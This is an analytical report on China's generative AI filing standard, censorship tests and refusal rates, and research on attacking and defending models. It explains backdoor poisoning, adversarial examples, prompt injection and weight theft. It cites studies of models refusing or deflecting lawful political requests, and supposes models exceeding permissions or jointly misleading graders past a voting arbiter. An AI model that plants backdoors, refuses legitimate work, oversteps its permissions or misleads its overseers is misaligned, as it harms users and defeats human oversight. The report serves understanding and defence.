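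Inside companies, safety and security specialists both face a problem that CAICT describes in its January 2026 report. Large firms usually put AI anquan in one department, although managing an AI system also involves engineers, lawyers and IT staff. As CAICT puts it, a small department has difficulty moving a big group. Security staff can at least cite a filing deadline when they need a colleague's attention.

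Regulation of AI agents may create jobs for people who can do safety research, as the filing system has already done for content security. ChinaTalk expects CAC to treat agents as it treated content on online platforms, by making companies liable for whatever goes wrong and leaving the technical solution to them. A company that could be punished because its agent emptied a customer's account would need people who can find out how the agent behaves under pressure, and a list of forbidden keywords would not help them much.

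## Content security: testing chatbots before release

Before filing a chatbot with CAC, a company must test it against a list of forbidden content. The testing rules first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that supports the government's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) then made them a national standard, effective 1 November 2025.

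Most of the numbers are the same in both documents. The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Of the pass marks below, only the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are in the body of the standard. The rest are in an appendix headed "for reference".

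### The 31 risks

The tests all refer to the same list of 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations of socialist core values** | 8 | Subverting state power; harming national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
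| **Discrimination** | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| **Commercial violations** | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| **Violations of other people's rights** | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| **Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine** | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers; answers that are no help to the user |

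The first three risks in the top group are political. Most governments also worry about terrorism, false information and illegal content, but those categories are broad enough for officials to use against political speech. Ethnic hatred, violence and pornography concern content moderators everywhere. The other 23 risks are mostly ordinary harms to consumers, businesses and the public, such as slander or bad medical advice.

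None of the 31 listed risks involves an attack on the model or loss of control. The list describes what an answer contains, so a forbidden statement counts the same whether or not a user tricked the model into producing it. The standard covers attacks separately, requiring companies to look for back doors, repair vulnerable software, monitor what users type for injection attacks and keep the training system apart from the one that serves the public. An assessor checks that companies have procedures and records for this work, but there is no pass mark for how well a model resists attack.

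In 2024, TC260 did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this, and the 2025 standard omits these warnings. TC260 had by then covered these dangers in its risk framework, so it may have dropped the warnings only because they were too general for a document made up of checkable requirements.

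### Choosing and labelling the training data

Suppose a company is building a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English. It first chooses sources of training data, such as websites, data suppliers and open datasets. Before collecting from each source, it checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect data from that source. After collection it samples again and applies the same limit.

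"Illegal and unhealthy" covers the first four groups, or 29 of the 31 risks. A website full of pirated novels could therefore fail, and so could a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Communist Party. The company may use data from outside the mainland, including from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but must combine it with domestic data in reasonable proportions, which the standard does not specify. The standard no longer includes TC260's earlier ban on using information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, although the 5 per cent limit probably excludes many of the same sites.

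The company then filters all the data using keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) or human spot checks. To test the filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean. The threshold for software is presumably higher because software misses some problems that people notice.

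Data with acceptable content can still fail if the company lacks licences or contracts for other people's datasets, records of what it collected itself, or consent from individuals whose personal information it uses.

Next, workers label examples that teach the model how to respond. Functional labelling teaches it to perform tasks, while safety labelling teaches it to avoid the listed risks. The company must train and test these workers, and the person who labels an item cannot also review it. Staff check samples of the functional labels and throw out the whole batch if they find forbidden content. Somebody must review every safety label.

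Companies do not always follow these rules. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published the results of its inspections of registered AI services. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. Leading developers had relied entirely on their suppliers to vet and train outsourced labellers.

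### Keywords and question banks

The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. At least 200 must relate to each of the eight risks under socialist core values, and at least 100 to each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company can largely choose the rest. There is no minimum for commercial violations, personal rights or inaccurate answers.

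Companies use keywords to help filter training data and catch forbidden requests from users. TC260 originally told companies to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set their own limits and announce them to users.

A keyword filter cannot easily tell a student's question about a banned organisation from an attempt to promote it. The company therefore has to test the model's answers as well, using three banks of questions that it updates every month.

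**The general bank** has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The company draws at least 1,000 questions for a test judged by people and at least 1,000 for a test judged by software. In both tests, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The standard allows one answer in ten to contain forbidden material, but it defines model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, before any further processing. A finished chatbot can have another filter between the model and the user, so the limit may be less lenient than it seems.

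A model could pass this test by refusing every question, since a refusal contains nothing forbidden. The other two banks make that harder.

**The must-refuse bank** has at least 500 questions, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The company draws at least 300 questions from the bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those drawn.

**The must-answer bank** also has at least 500 questions. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of at least 300 questions.

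A chatbot that refuses every question about the Chinese government should therefore fail. It has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the list, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the official account. However, companies write the questions themselves, so one that wants an easy pass can fill the must-answer bank with uncontroversial questions, such as the heights of mountains or the dates of dynasties, as long as it covers each required subject.

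### Does the chatbot pass?

These are invented results for the company's chatbot:

| Test | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 3,868 of 4,000 items clean (96.7%) | At least 96% | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 98.4% clean | At least 98% | Pass |
| General bank, judged by people | 929 of 1,000 answers clean (92.9%) | At least 90% | Pass |
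| General bank, judged by software | 916 of 1,000 answers clean (91.6%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Must-refuse bank | 288 of 300 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| Must-answer bank | 21 of 300 refused (7%) | At most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot fails because it is too cautious. The assessor marks the whole item on model output non-compliant if any part misses its target, so the good results on the other banks do not help.

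To pass, the chatbot may refuse no more than 15 of the must-answer questions, so it has to answer at least six more of them. The engineers could make it less cautious in general, but then it might also answer some of the must-refuse questions. If it answers more than three additional questions of that kind, it will fail that test instead. A better solution is to train it on pairs of similar questions, one that it must answer and one that it must refuse.

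Real models' scores vary widely. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. Another 203 were new and concerned the Chinese constitution. Three AI judges, which legal experts had corrected on disputed cases, assessed the answers.

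Among the Chinese models, Qwen3 scored 98.0 per cent, Kimi K2 96.8, GLM-4.7 91.6 and the older Yi-34B 73.2. Five of the 11 foreign models also met the threshold, including Claude 4.5 with 98.3 per cent and GPT-5.1 with 95.7. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on the constitution and socialist core values, and narrower on commercial matters.

A high score in this study does not mean that a model would pass the official assessment. Cui and colleagues found that some models scored well because they refused borderline questions, and the must-answer bank is meant to catch such refusals. The judging is also less exact than the scores' decimal places suggest. Three legal experts labelled 249 of the answers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that scores 91 per cent might therefore fail with a stricter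 judge.

### Filing with the regulator

The next step was the assessment report. Under TC260's 2024 rules, the company could do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It had to mark every requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or an explanation. If it failed a requirement, it could describe what it had tried and how it planned to comply later, so a failure did not automatically end the process. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

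The next steps appear in the Guangzhou city government's guide to filing, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It submits the form with its assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra moderation layer switched on and some without.
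4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
5. The provincial office sends successful applications to CAC, which does its own review of the documents and the technology.
6. CAC issues a filing number, or the company has to start again.

The two kinds of account let officials see how much of a chatbot's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filter around it. They also help the regulator catch companies that test themselves with easy questions.

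An app that only calls a CAC-approved model goes through a lighter procedure called registration (登记). The Guangzhou guide does not require an assessment report for these apps. The police take a stricter view, according to Lianhe Zaobao. They complain that many companies think compliance is the model developer's job, and insist that anyone who offers such an app to the public is responsible for registering and assessing it.

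CAC's list has grown quickly. It had 611 generative AI services on the day the standard took effect, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025). A year later, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reported 1,245 services and 955 registered apps. ChinaTalk's count of more than 6,000 filings is much higher, probably because it includes algorithm filings, which follow a separate procedure.

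Most changes in 2026 appear to have supplemented the standard rather than revised its tests. In September, CAC announced filings for three generative AI services that run on phones, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The 2025 standard already required phones running such services to carry a keyword list or similar filter, keep safety logs and download updates when they go online. The standards administration has also ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, the first named being the basic anquan requirements for agents (Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026)).

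After approval, the company must still report serious incidents at once under TC260's emergency guidelines if, for example, they affect more than 10,000 users or happen five times within 24 hours. A serious violation of socialist core values is one such incident. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("Key Developments in China's AI Governance in 2025") finds that penalties have mostly concerned forbidden content and missing filings. In June 2025, for instance, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose characters had produced vulgar material.

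### How the models answer political questions

Independent researchers have tested how Chinese models respond to political questions. The refusal rates they found are not comparable with the official pass marks, because the researchers chose subjects that China censors, and many of their questions would belong in a must-refuse bank.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No foreign model refused more than 3 per cent.

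Some of the answers were worse than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

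Pan and Xu considered whether the models had simply learned from censored Chinese data. If so, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect. These results are consistent with regulation causing the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove it.

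They also sent their questions directly to the models through programming interfaces, which can bypass the filters in a consumer app. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested the apps by asking three chatbots questions in Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three kept to Beijing's official positions and repeated authorised wording when a question touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule.

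*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise experiment. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1 per cent of the English requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities. American models refused 22.9 per cent of the same requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

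Whether a request involved organising people affected refusals more than whether it criticised the government. Averaged over all the places, the Chinese models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people *in support of* the government, but 41.7 per cent of requests to express criticism without organising anyone. This matches the wording of the standard, which mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern.

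When the experiment was repeated in Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, but the gap between requests about China and those about other places was much smaller. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers deflected the request, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. A study that counts only outright refusals will therefore miss many cases in which models avoid answering in Chinese.

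Many of these refusals go beyond the standard, under which companies should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce forbidden material, and answer all others. A peaceful petition in support of the government does not seem extreme. But once a chatbot is on the market, the known penalties are mostly for saying too much, so its developer has good reason to make it more cautious than the tests require.

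### The effect on useful answers

Content security seems to restrict users little outside Chinese politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of prompts in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese on a broad range of social subjects. GPT-4.1's refusal rate was 3.9 per cent and GPT-5's was 1.2 per cent.

Political filters sometimes block harmless questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers, or 0.08 per cent. Models from other providers refused nothing. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, apparently because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 answered all 20 affected questions when the researchers reached it through another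 company's service, which suggests some of the filtering happens outside the model. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and they suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

These refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested whether 19 models would assist with information operations, included 50 true claims critical of China. It concluded that political censorship, not safety training, explained part of the reluctance of models from two Chinese laboratories.

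### Public safety and Party rule

The official reason for the tests is that generative AI is now widely used and has created many new cybersecurity risks, so the country urgently needs a safety baseline. CAC presents filing as a way to promote innovation and orderly use of the technology. The rules on consent, privacy, children and medical advice support this account, since they would protect users under any government.

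Critics think the first priority is keeping the Party in power. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, describes the controls as a response to fear that AI could threaten the Party's power. CSET points out that a draft of the companion standard on training data treats censoring criticism of Party rule as part of anquan, alongside physical safety and preventing disinformation (CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*).

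The numbers in the standard mostly support the critics' view of its priorities. It requires at least 200 keywords and 50 general test questions for subversion, but no keywords and only 20 questions for dangerously wrong medical advice. The bank of questions a chatbot must refuse has to cover political offences and discrimination, but not fraud or privacy. Whether a service has to file depends on whether it could influence opinion or mobilise people, rather than on how badly it could injure somebody. Still, discrimination gets as many test questions per risk as subversion, which would be odd if the Party's security were the only concern.

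It is also uncertain how strictly officials enforce the less political rules. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the most demanding rules, such as those on personal data and copyright, while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The police inspections of 2026 somewhat support this doubt. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the police told companies that they must file to enter the market, but that filing does not prove a service is safe. The police also complained that most operators focus on making models "say fewer wrong things" and neglect to control how data moves through their systems.

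## Protecting models from attack

Official content tests check a chatbot's answers rather than its defences, so a chatbot can pass all of them and still be easy to attack. Chinese research on those defences comes mainly from universities, security companies and CAICT. *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety* (Jiang, Ma and Wu, 2025), a graduate textbook from Fudan University, shows how researchers divide up the subject. Despite the word "safety" in the title, seven of its 11 chapters are about attackers and how to stop them. These attackers corrupt training data, mislead a finished model, plant back doors in it or copy it.

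### How the attacks work

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which tiny changes to the pixels would most lower the correct label's score. The attacker makes those changes and repeats the process until the model mislabels the picture, which is then called an adversarial example. An attacker without the parameters can calculate the changes on a similar model, or find them by querying the target model many times. Yu-Gang Jiang, who co-wrote the Fudan textbook, proposed the first such "black-box" attack on video recognition models.

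Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. In its simplest form, it makes a model perform worse. A more precise form is the back door, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training pictures and gives them all the same false label. The model learns to connect the pattern with that label but behaves normally when the pattern is absent, so ordinary testing will miss the back door unless a tester happens to use the pattern. Jiang also developed the first attacks of both kinds on video recognition models.

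Training data can be bad even when no one has tampered with it. In its January 2026 report, CAICT cites a Tsinghua study which found that 46.6 per cent of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models was polluted, and that GPT-5 still used the same vocabulary. A model's vocabulary is the list of text fragments it reads and writes. Developers usually compile it from strings that are common in a sample of text, so junk in the list suggests junk in the sample. A string needs to be only fairly common to get its own entry, so the figure does not mean that nearly half of the Chinese training text was bad. CAICT discusses this case together with deliberately planted back doors, although the pollution could easily have come from careless collection of web pages.

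Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The clearest Chinese example is the weakness in OpenClaw that CNCERT warned about, although CNCERT did not report any theft.

Attackers can also steal a model, either by breaking in and copying its weights (its trained parameters) or by training another model on its answers. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report", 2024) treats this mainly as a loss of intellectual property and trade secrets, and recommends encrypting the most important parameters. It names no Chinese company that has lost a model this way. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have less to steal, but a bank that has trained an open-weight model further on its own records still has something to protect. Theft also makes other attacks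 easier, because an attacker who has the weights can calculate adversarial examples exactly.

The last class of attack targets the ordinary software around a model. CAICT's best example is Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. When companies used it to run DeepSeek privately, Ollama by default left a network port open and required no login, so a stranger could connect remotely to take sensitive material, feed in false information or stop the service. Companies often run a model privately to keep their data safe, and CAICT recommends local deployment for finance, medicine and education. But a careless installation of Ollama could have left the data more exposed than a well-run commercial service would.

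AI software other than Ollama has also had security problems. CAICT notes that in October 2024 researchers disclosed flaws in several open-source AI projects, including ChuanhuChatGPT and LocalAI, and that some of these flaws could let an attacker run code remotely. In 2021, the security company 360 found more than 150 vulnerabilities in seven machine-learning frameworks and over 200 more in the software those frameworks depended on.

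### Why CAICT thinks attack is easier than defence

CAICT describes the contest between attackers and defenders as *yi gong nan shou* (易攻难守, "easy to attack, hard to defend"). Breaking into a computer used to take technical skill, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules. Specialists also use optimisation methods to search for weaknesses automatically. Defenders have to protect the data, the model and the development process separately, which CAICT compares to replacing one wall with many pieces of a jigsaw.

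Companies that build on another developer's model are in an even weaker position. They often do not know what data went into it or how its parameters work, so they can only add protections outside the model.

This is a fair description of attacks on the model itself, which have no complete remedy, but it fits the Ollama case much less well. An administrator can close a port and require a password in a few minutes, without any AI research. Some of the easiest improvements in AI security are probably simple fixes like these.

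CAICT recommends a different defence for each stage of a model's life:

- **Training:** Developers should check where data comes from and clean it. The Tsinghua researchers, with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Ant Group, built a tool that finds polluted entries in a vocabulary.
- **Testing:** A "red team" should play the attacker before release, over many turns of conversation and with images as well as text.
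- **Deployment:** Engineers should scan the supporting software. A tool from Tencent's Zhuque Lab checks 30 AI components, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and administration pages.
- **Use:** Guardrails should check what goes into a model and what comes out. The simplest ones look for keywords, better ones judge meaning, and a further layer limits what an agent may do. Postal Savings Bank of China combines a word filter with a small trained model.

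Most of these measures depend on somebody recognising the attack or flaw. CAICT itself thinks patching one problem after another is no longer enough, and that defenders must prepare for risks they do not yet know about. Wu Jiangxing's theory starts from the same criticism.

### Wu Jiangxing's endogenous security

Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, heads a national research centre on digital switching systems in Zhengzhou. Wu first developed endogenous security for networks and computers. The editorial *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction* (Wu Jiangxing, 2026) presents the same idea as a research priority for AI products.

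The theory holds that every piece of software and hardware has hidden side effects as well as its intended function. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a survey of the field, compares them to the side effects of a medicine. Since engineers cannot find and remove them all, they should design the system so that no single flaw can determine its behavior. The system's structure then provides security without relying on a list of known attacks.

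The structure is dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, or DHR. "Redundancy" means that several components do the same job, "heterogeneous" that they do it in different ways, and "dynamic" that the set of components changes over time. It works like this:

1. The system sends each input to several versions of a component, which differ in their hardware, software, algorithms or parameters.
2. Each version produces an output on its own.
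3. An arbiter compares the outputs and chooses one, for example by majority vote.
4. If one version disagrees with the others, the arbiter marks it as suspect.
5. A scheduler cleans, resets or replaces the suspect version. It can also change versions at intervals, so that an attacker has less time to study them.

Suppose a car has three models that classify road signs, and a vandal's sticker makes one of them mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The other two still classify it correctly, so the car stops. The arbiter that compares their outputs doesn't need any information about sticker attacks.

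The last step works differently for AI than for ordinary software. A reset can remove malicious code that an intruder has planted on a server. A sticker on a sign does not alter the model that reads it, so the model will make the same mistake after a restart. The scheduler therefore has to replace the model with one that does not share the weakness, which someone must have trained in advance.

### The arithmetic of three models

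Suppose an attack has a probability of 0.1 of fooling any one of the three models, and that success against one makes success against the others neither more nor less likely. An attack wins the vote if it fools exactly two models or all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The factor of 3 is needed because any of the three models could be the one the attack fails to fool. The vote cuts the attacker's chance of success from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

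The vote can also reveal failed attacks. The probability that the attack fools exactly one model is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.243, so for each attack that succeeds, nearly nine others fail and leave a visible disagreement. The system has to use these disagreements to block the attacker or change the models, because a determined attacker will try more than once. If nobody responded, the chance of at least one success against the vote in 100 independent attempts would be about 94 per cent.

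Everything so far assumes that the models fail independently, which the survey calls the core assumption of DHR. If every attack that fools one model also fools the other two, the vote changes nothing and the arbiter never detects a disagreement. The middle row of the table assumes that half of all attacks fool either all three models or none, and that the models fail independently on the rest. The chance that an attack fools the majority is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064.

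| How the models fail | Chance that an attack fools at least two |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.028 |
| Together for half of all attacks | 0.064 |
| Always together | 0.1 |

Taking a majority vote among models can even help the attacker. If an attack fools each of three independent models with probability 0.6, it fools at least two of them with probability 0.648. Voting reduces errors only when each model is right more than half the time.

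### Testing the idea on deep learning

*Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to neural networks. Wu Jiangxing was a co-author, and the team came from the Zhengzhou centre, the People's Liberation Army's Information Engineering University, Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing and several other universities.

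In one experiment, researchers processed about 10,000 photographs from five categories in different ways. One method kept mainly the outlines of objects, for example, and others kept measures of texture. The researchers trained a copy of a standard image-recognition network on each version, then attacked one copy at a time. Even when the attacked model's accuracy fell below 1 per cent, other models could still get more than 90 per cent of the pictures right. That is close to the independence that DHR needs, though the task was easy, with only five possible answers.

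Zhang and colleagues also trained groups of three networks to recognise 100 categories. In a harder test, the attacker targeted all three networks at once. Accuracy fell, but they report that their method held up better than earlier ones, though its stronger setting reduced performance by about 4 per cent. One of the earlier methods came from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which pointed out that simply averaging several networks ignores how they interact.

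The results on back doors are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues planted back doors in language models using six methods, cleaned each model in three ways, and used the three cleaned versions to teach one new model. The attacks' average success rate fell to 24 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed at around 80 per cent. A trigger that still works about a quarter of the time is a serious weakness, though they describe the back doors as eradicated. The new model is also a single model with no arbiter, so the experiment tests diversity in training rather than DHR.

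The data poisoning tests used networks of academic papers linked by citations, and models had to work out each paper's subject. The attacker altered the links at rates of up to 25 per cent. Averaged over ten runs, a system that combined three models lost less accuracy than the alternatives.

Most of these experiments tested only the "heterogeneous redundancy" in DHR. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to study how to choose between outputs and how to use feedback to change the models. They used simple voting and averaging, which can give different results. Suppose two models give the right label a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45, while a fooled model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The right label wins a majority vote by two to one, but if the system averages the probabilities, the wrong label wins by 0.63 to 0.37. This is a real danger for systems that average, because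 adversarial examples often make a model very confident in a wrong answer.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

The main objection to DHR for AI is that attacks often transfer from one model to another. Teams that write operating systems separately seldom make exactly the same programming error, but neural networks with different designs may still learn much the same features if they are trained on similar pictures in similar ways. A picture that fools one network therefore has a good chance of fooling another. Zhang and colleagues admit this, which is why they put so much effort into making their models different.

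In their own demonstration, they used a printed patch meant to hide the person holding it from an object detector. They designed it against one model, but it also fooled a second, and only the third detected the person. They present this as a success for the combined system, but a majority vote would have missed the person two to one, and the arbiter would have marked the only correct model as suspect. The system could instead sound an alarm whenever any model detects a person, but it would then also pass on every model's false alarms.

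Three models trained on one poisoned dataset may all acquire the same back door, however different their designs are. Chatbots that different companies have built on the same open-weight model could also share its weaknesses.

Researchers on endogenous security call failures that differ between versions "differential-mode" and failures that all versions share "common-mode". *Security&safety issues and endogenous security for intelligent connected vehicles* reports that DHR suppressed 100 per cent of differential-mode faults when testers deliberately inserted faults into a car's systems. This is impressive engineering, but comparing versions should catch differential-mode faults. It is harder to determine how many attacks on AI are common-mode.

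Zhang and colleagues have a good reply to part of the objection. An attack may make several models wrong in different ways. If one model classifies a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign and another classifies it as a no-parking sign, the arbiter receives three different answers and can detect a problem, though not which answer is right. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer must make all the models give it, which is much harder. The figure of 0.028 is therefore a worst case for independent models with many possible answers. The reply doesn't help when there is only one possible wrong answer, as with a detector that reports only whether a person is present.

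Engineers can also make attacks less likely to transfer between models by training the models on different data, or by rewarding them during training for making different mistakes, which is roughly what Pang and colleagues did. It is less clear how well this works against an attacker who knows the whole system. Zhang and colleagues report that their object detector resisted attacks in an international hacking contest, but they organised the contest themselves and showed the contestants only one of the models. Keeping the other models secret is a legitimate precaution for a real system, but an insider or a thief might obtain them all, so the contest was a weak test of the architecture.

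Researchers close to the field also see gaps in the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by Fang Binxing, argues that tests of how AI systems withstand attacks and failures lack realistic scenarios and that researchers have neglected large models. The survey treats "structure determines security" as a founding principle of endogenous security, but *AI for Engineering* (Wu Jiangxing, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar phrase a scientific conjecture and proposes testing it with a large new research facility.

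### What it costs

Three models of similar size need about three times the computing power of one, and the arbiter has to wait for at least two of them before it can find a majority. This may be acceptable for a small network that recognizes road signs. For a chatbot with millions of users, it could triple the largest running cost. Developers would also have to train or buy several good models that are genuinely different.

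The survey gives a much lower figure, less than 3 per cent of processor and memory use. But this figure comes from a trial of an endogenous security system in a 5G telephone network, so it is weak evidence of how much computing power several large AI models would need. *Output difference feedback and system benefit control based dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture* proposes a way to schedule the components that balances security against computing load, so researchers do consider the load a problem.

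An arbiter can easily compare two labels, but two correct answers from chatbots may have no sentence in common. The arbiter would need to check whether they mean the same thing, probably by using another language model, and an attacker could then try to fool the arbiter. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their approach can protect large language models from injection and jailbreaking.

### When nobody is attacking

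Wu Jiangxing, one of China's best-known security engineers, claims that endogenous security does more than stop attackers. In a January 2026 talk in Chengdu, covered in Global Times' *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防* ("Generative AI Evolves Faster: How to Guard Against New Challenges", 2026), he argued that most current problems with AI are internal failures with no attacker, so exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends are of little use against them. Wu is therefore offering a security architecture as a remedy for problems that, by the tests of direction and intent, belong to AI safety.

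The arithmetic supports this claim up to a point, since it is the same whether a sticker or a shadow makes a model fail. If three models misread shadows independently, a vote will correct most of the errors. *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2023 paper by Brando, Serra and colleagues in Barcelona, reaches a similar conclusion but starts from functional safety rather than attacks. It argues that redundant and diverse networks can help deep learning meet functional safety rules.

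The second version can be a set of fixed rules instead of a neural network. CAICT describes scheduling systems for coal mines in which fixed safety rules check each of the model's decisions. The rules cannot plan a mine's work, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model, and they cost far less to run than a second large model.

A vote among several models can catch some hallucinations but not others. If three chatbots each make up a birthday for an obscure poet, they will probably give different dates, and the disagreement is a useful warning. If they were all trained on the same popular myth, they will agree on it. Wu Jiangxing cites OpenAI research to argue that hallucination is unavoidable because it comes from the statistics of the training data. That is a good argument against relying on better training alone, but it is also a reason to doubt the vote, because competing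 models are trained on much of the same data.

DHR offers less protection against a model that pursues the wrong goal. It could help if only one model misbehaved, for example by exceeding its permissions. The scheduler could then remove that model without its cooperation, as long as it could not tamper with the scheduler. But developers train many models in similar ways, and if that training rewards pleasing human graders, the models may all learn to flatter or mislead people. The arbiter compares the models' answers with one another, not with what people want, so it would raise no alarm if all three answers matched.

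Somebody therefore has to set a standard from outside the system. In the same talk, Wu Jiangxing called for credible AI testing standards, modelled on the car industry's quality and safety regulation, that regulators could enforce and that would give users a reason to trust the product.

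## AI as a matter of national security

While engineers such as Wu Jiangxing try to make particular systems hard to attack, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, worries about how AI affects the country and the Communist Party. That includes foreign-built AI that Chinese engineers cannot repair. The ministry works from a doctrine that Xi Jinping announced in 2014, *zongti guojia anquan guan* (总体国家安全观), usually translated as the "holistic" approach to national security.

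### The holistic doctrine

Xi's original list of security fields had 11 entries, including military, economic, ecological and nuclear security. AI was not among them, and the closest entries were technology and information. The Party has since added many more fields, including AI, data, biology, outer space and the deep sea. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes this expansion as a way of bringing more policy areas under centralised Party control.

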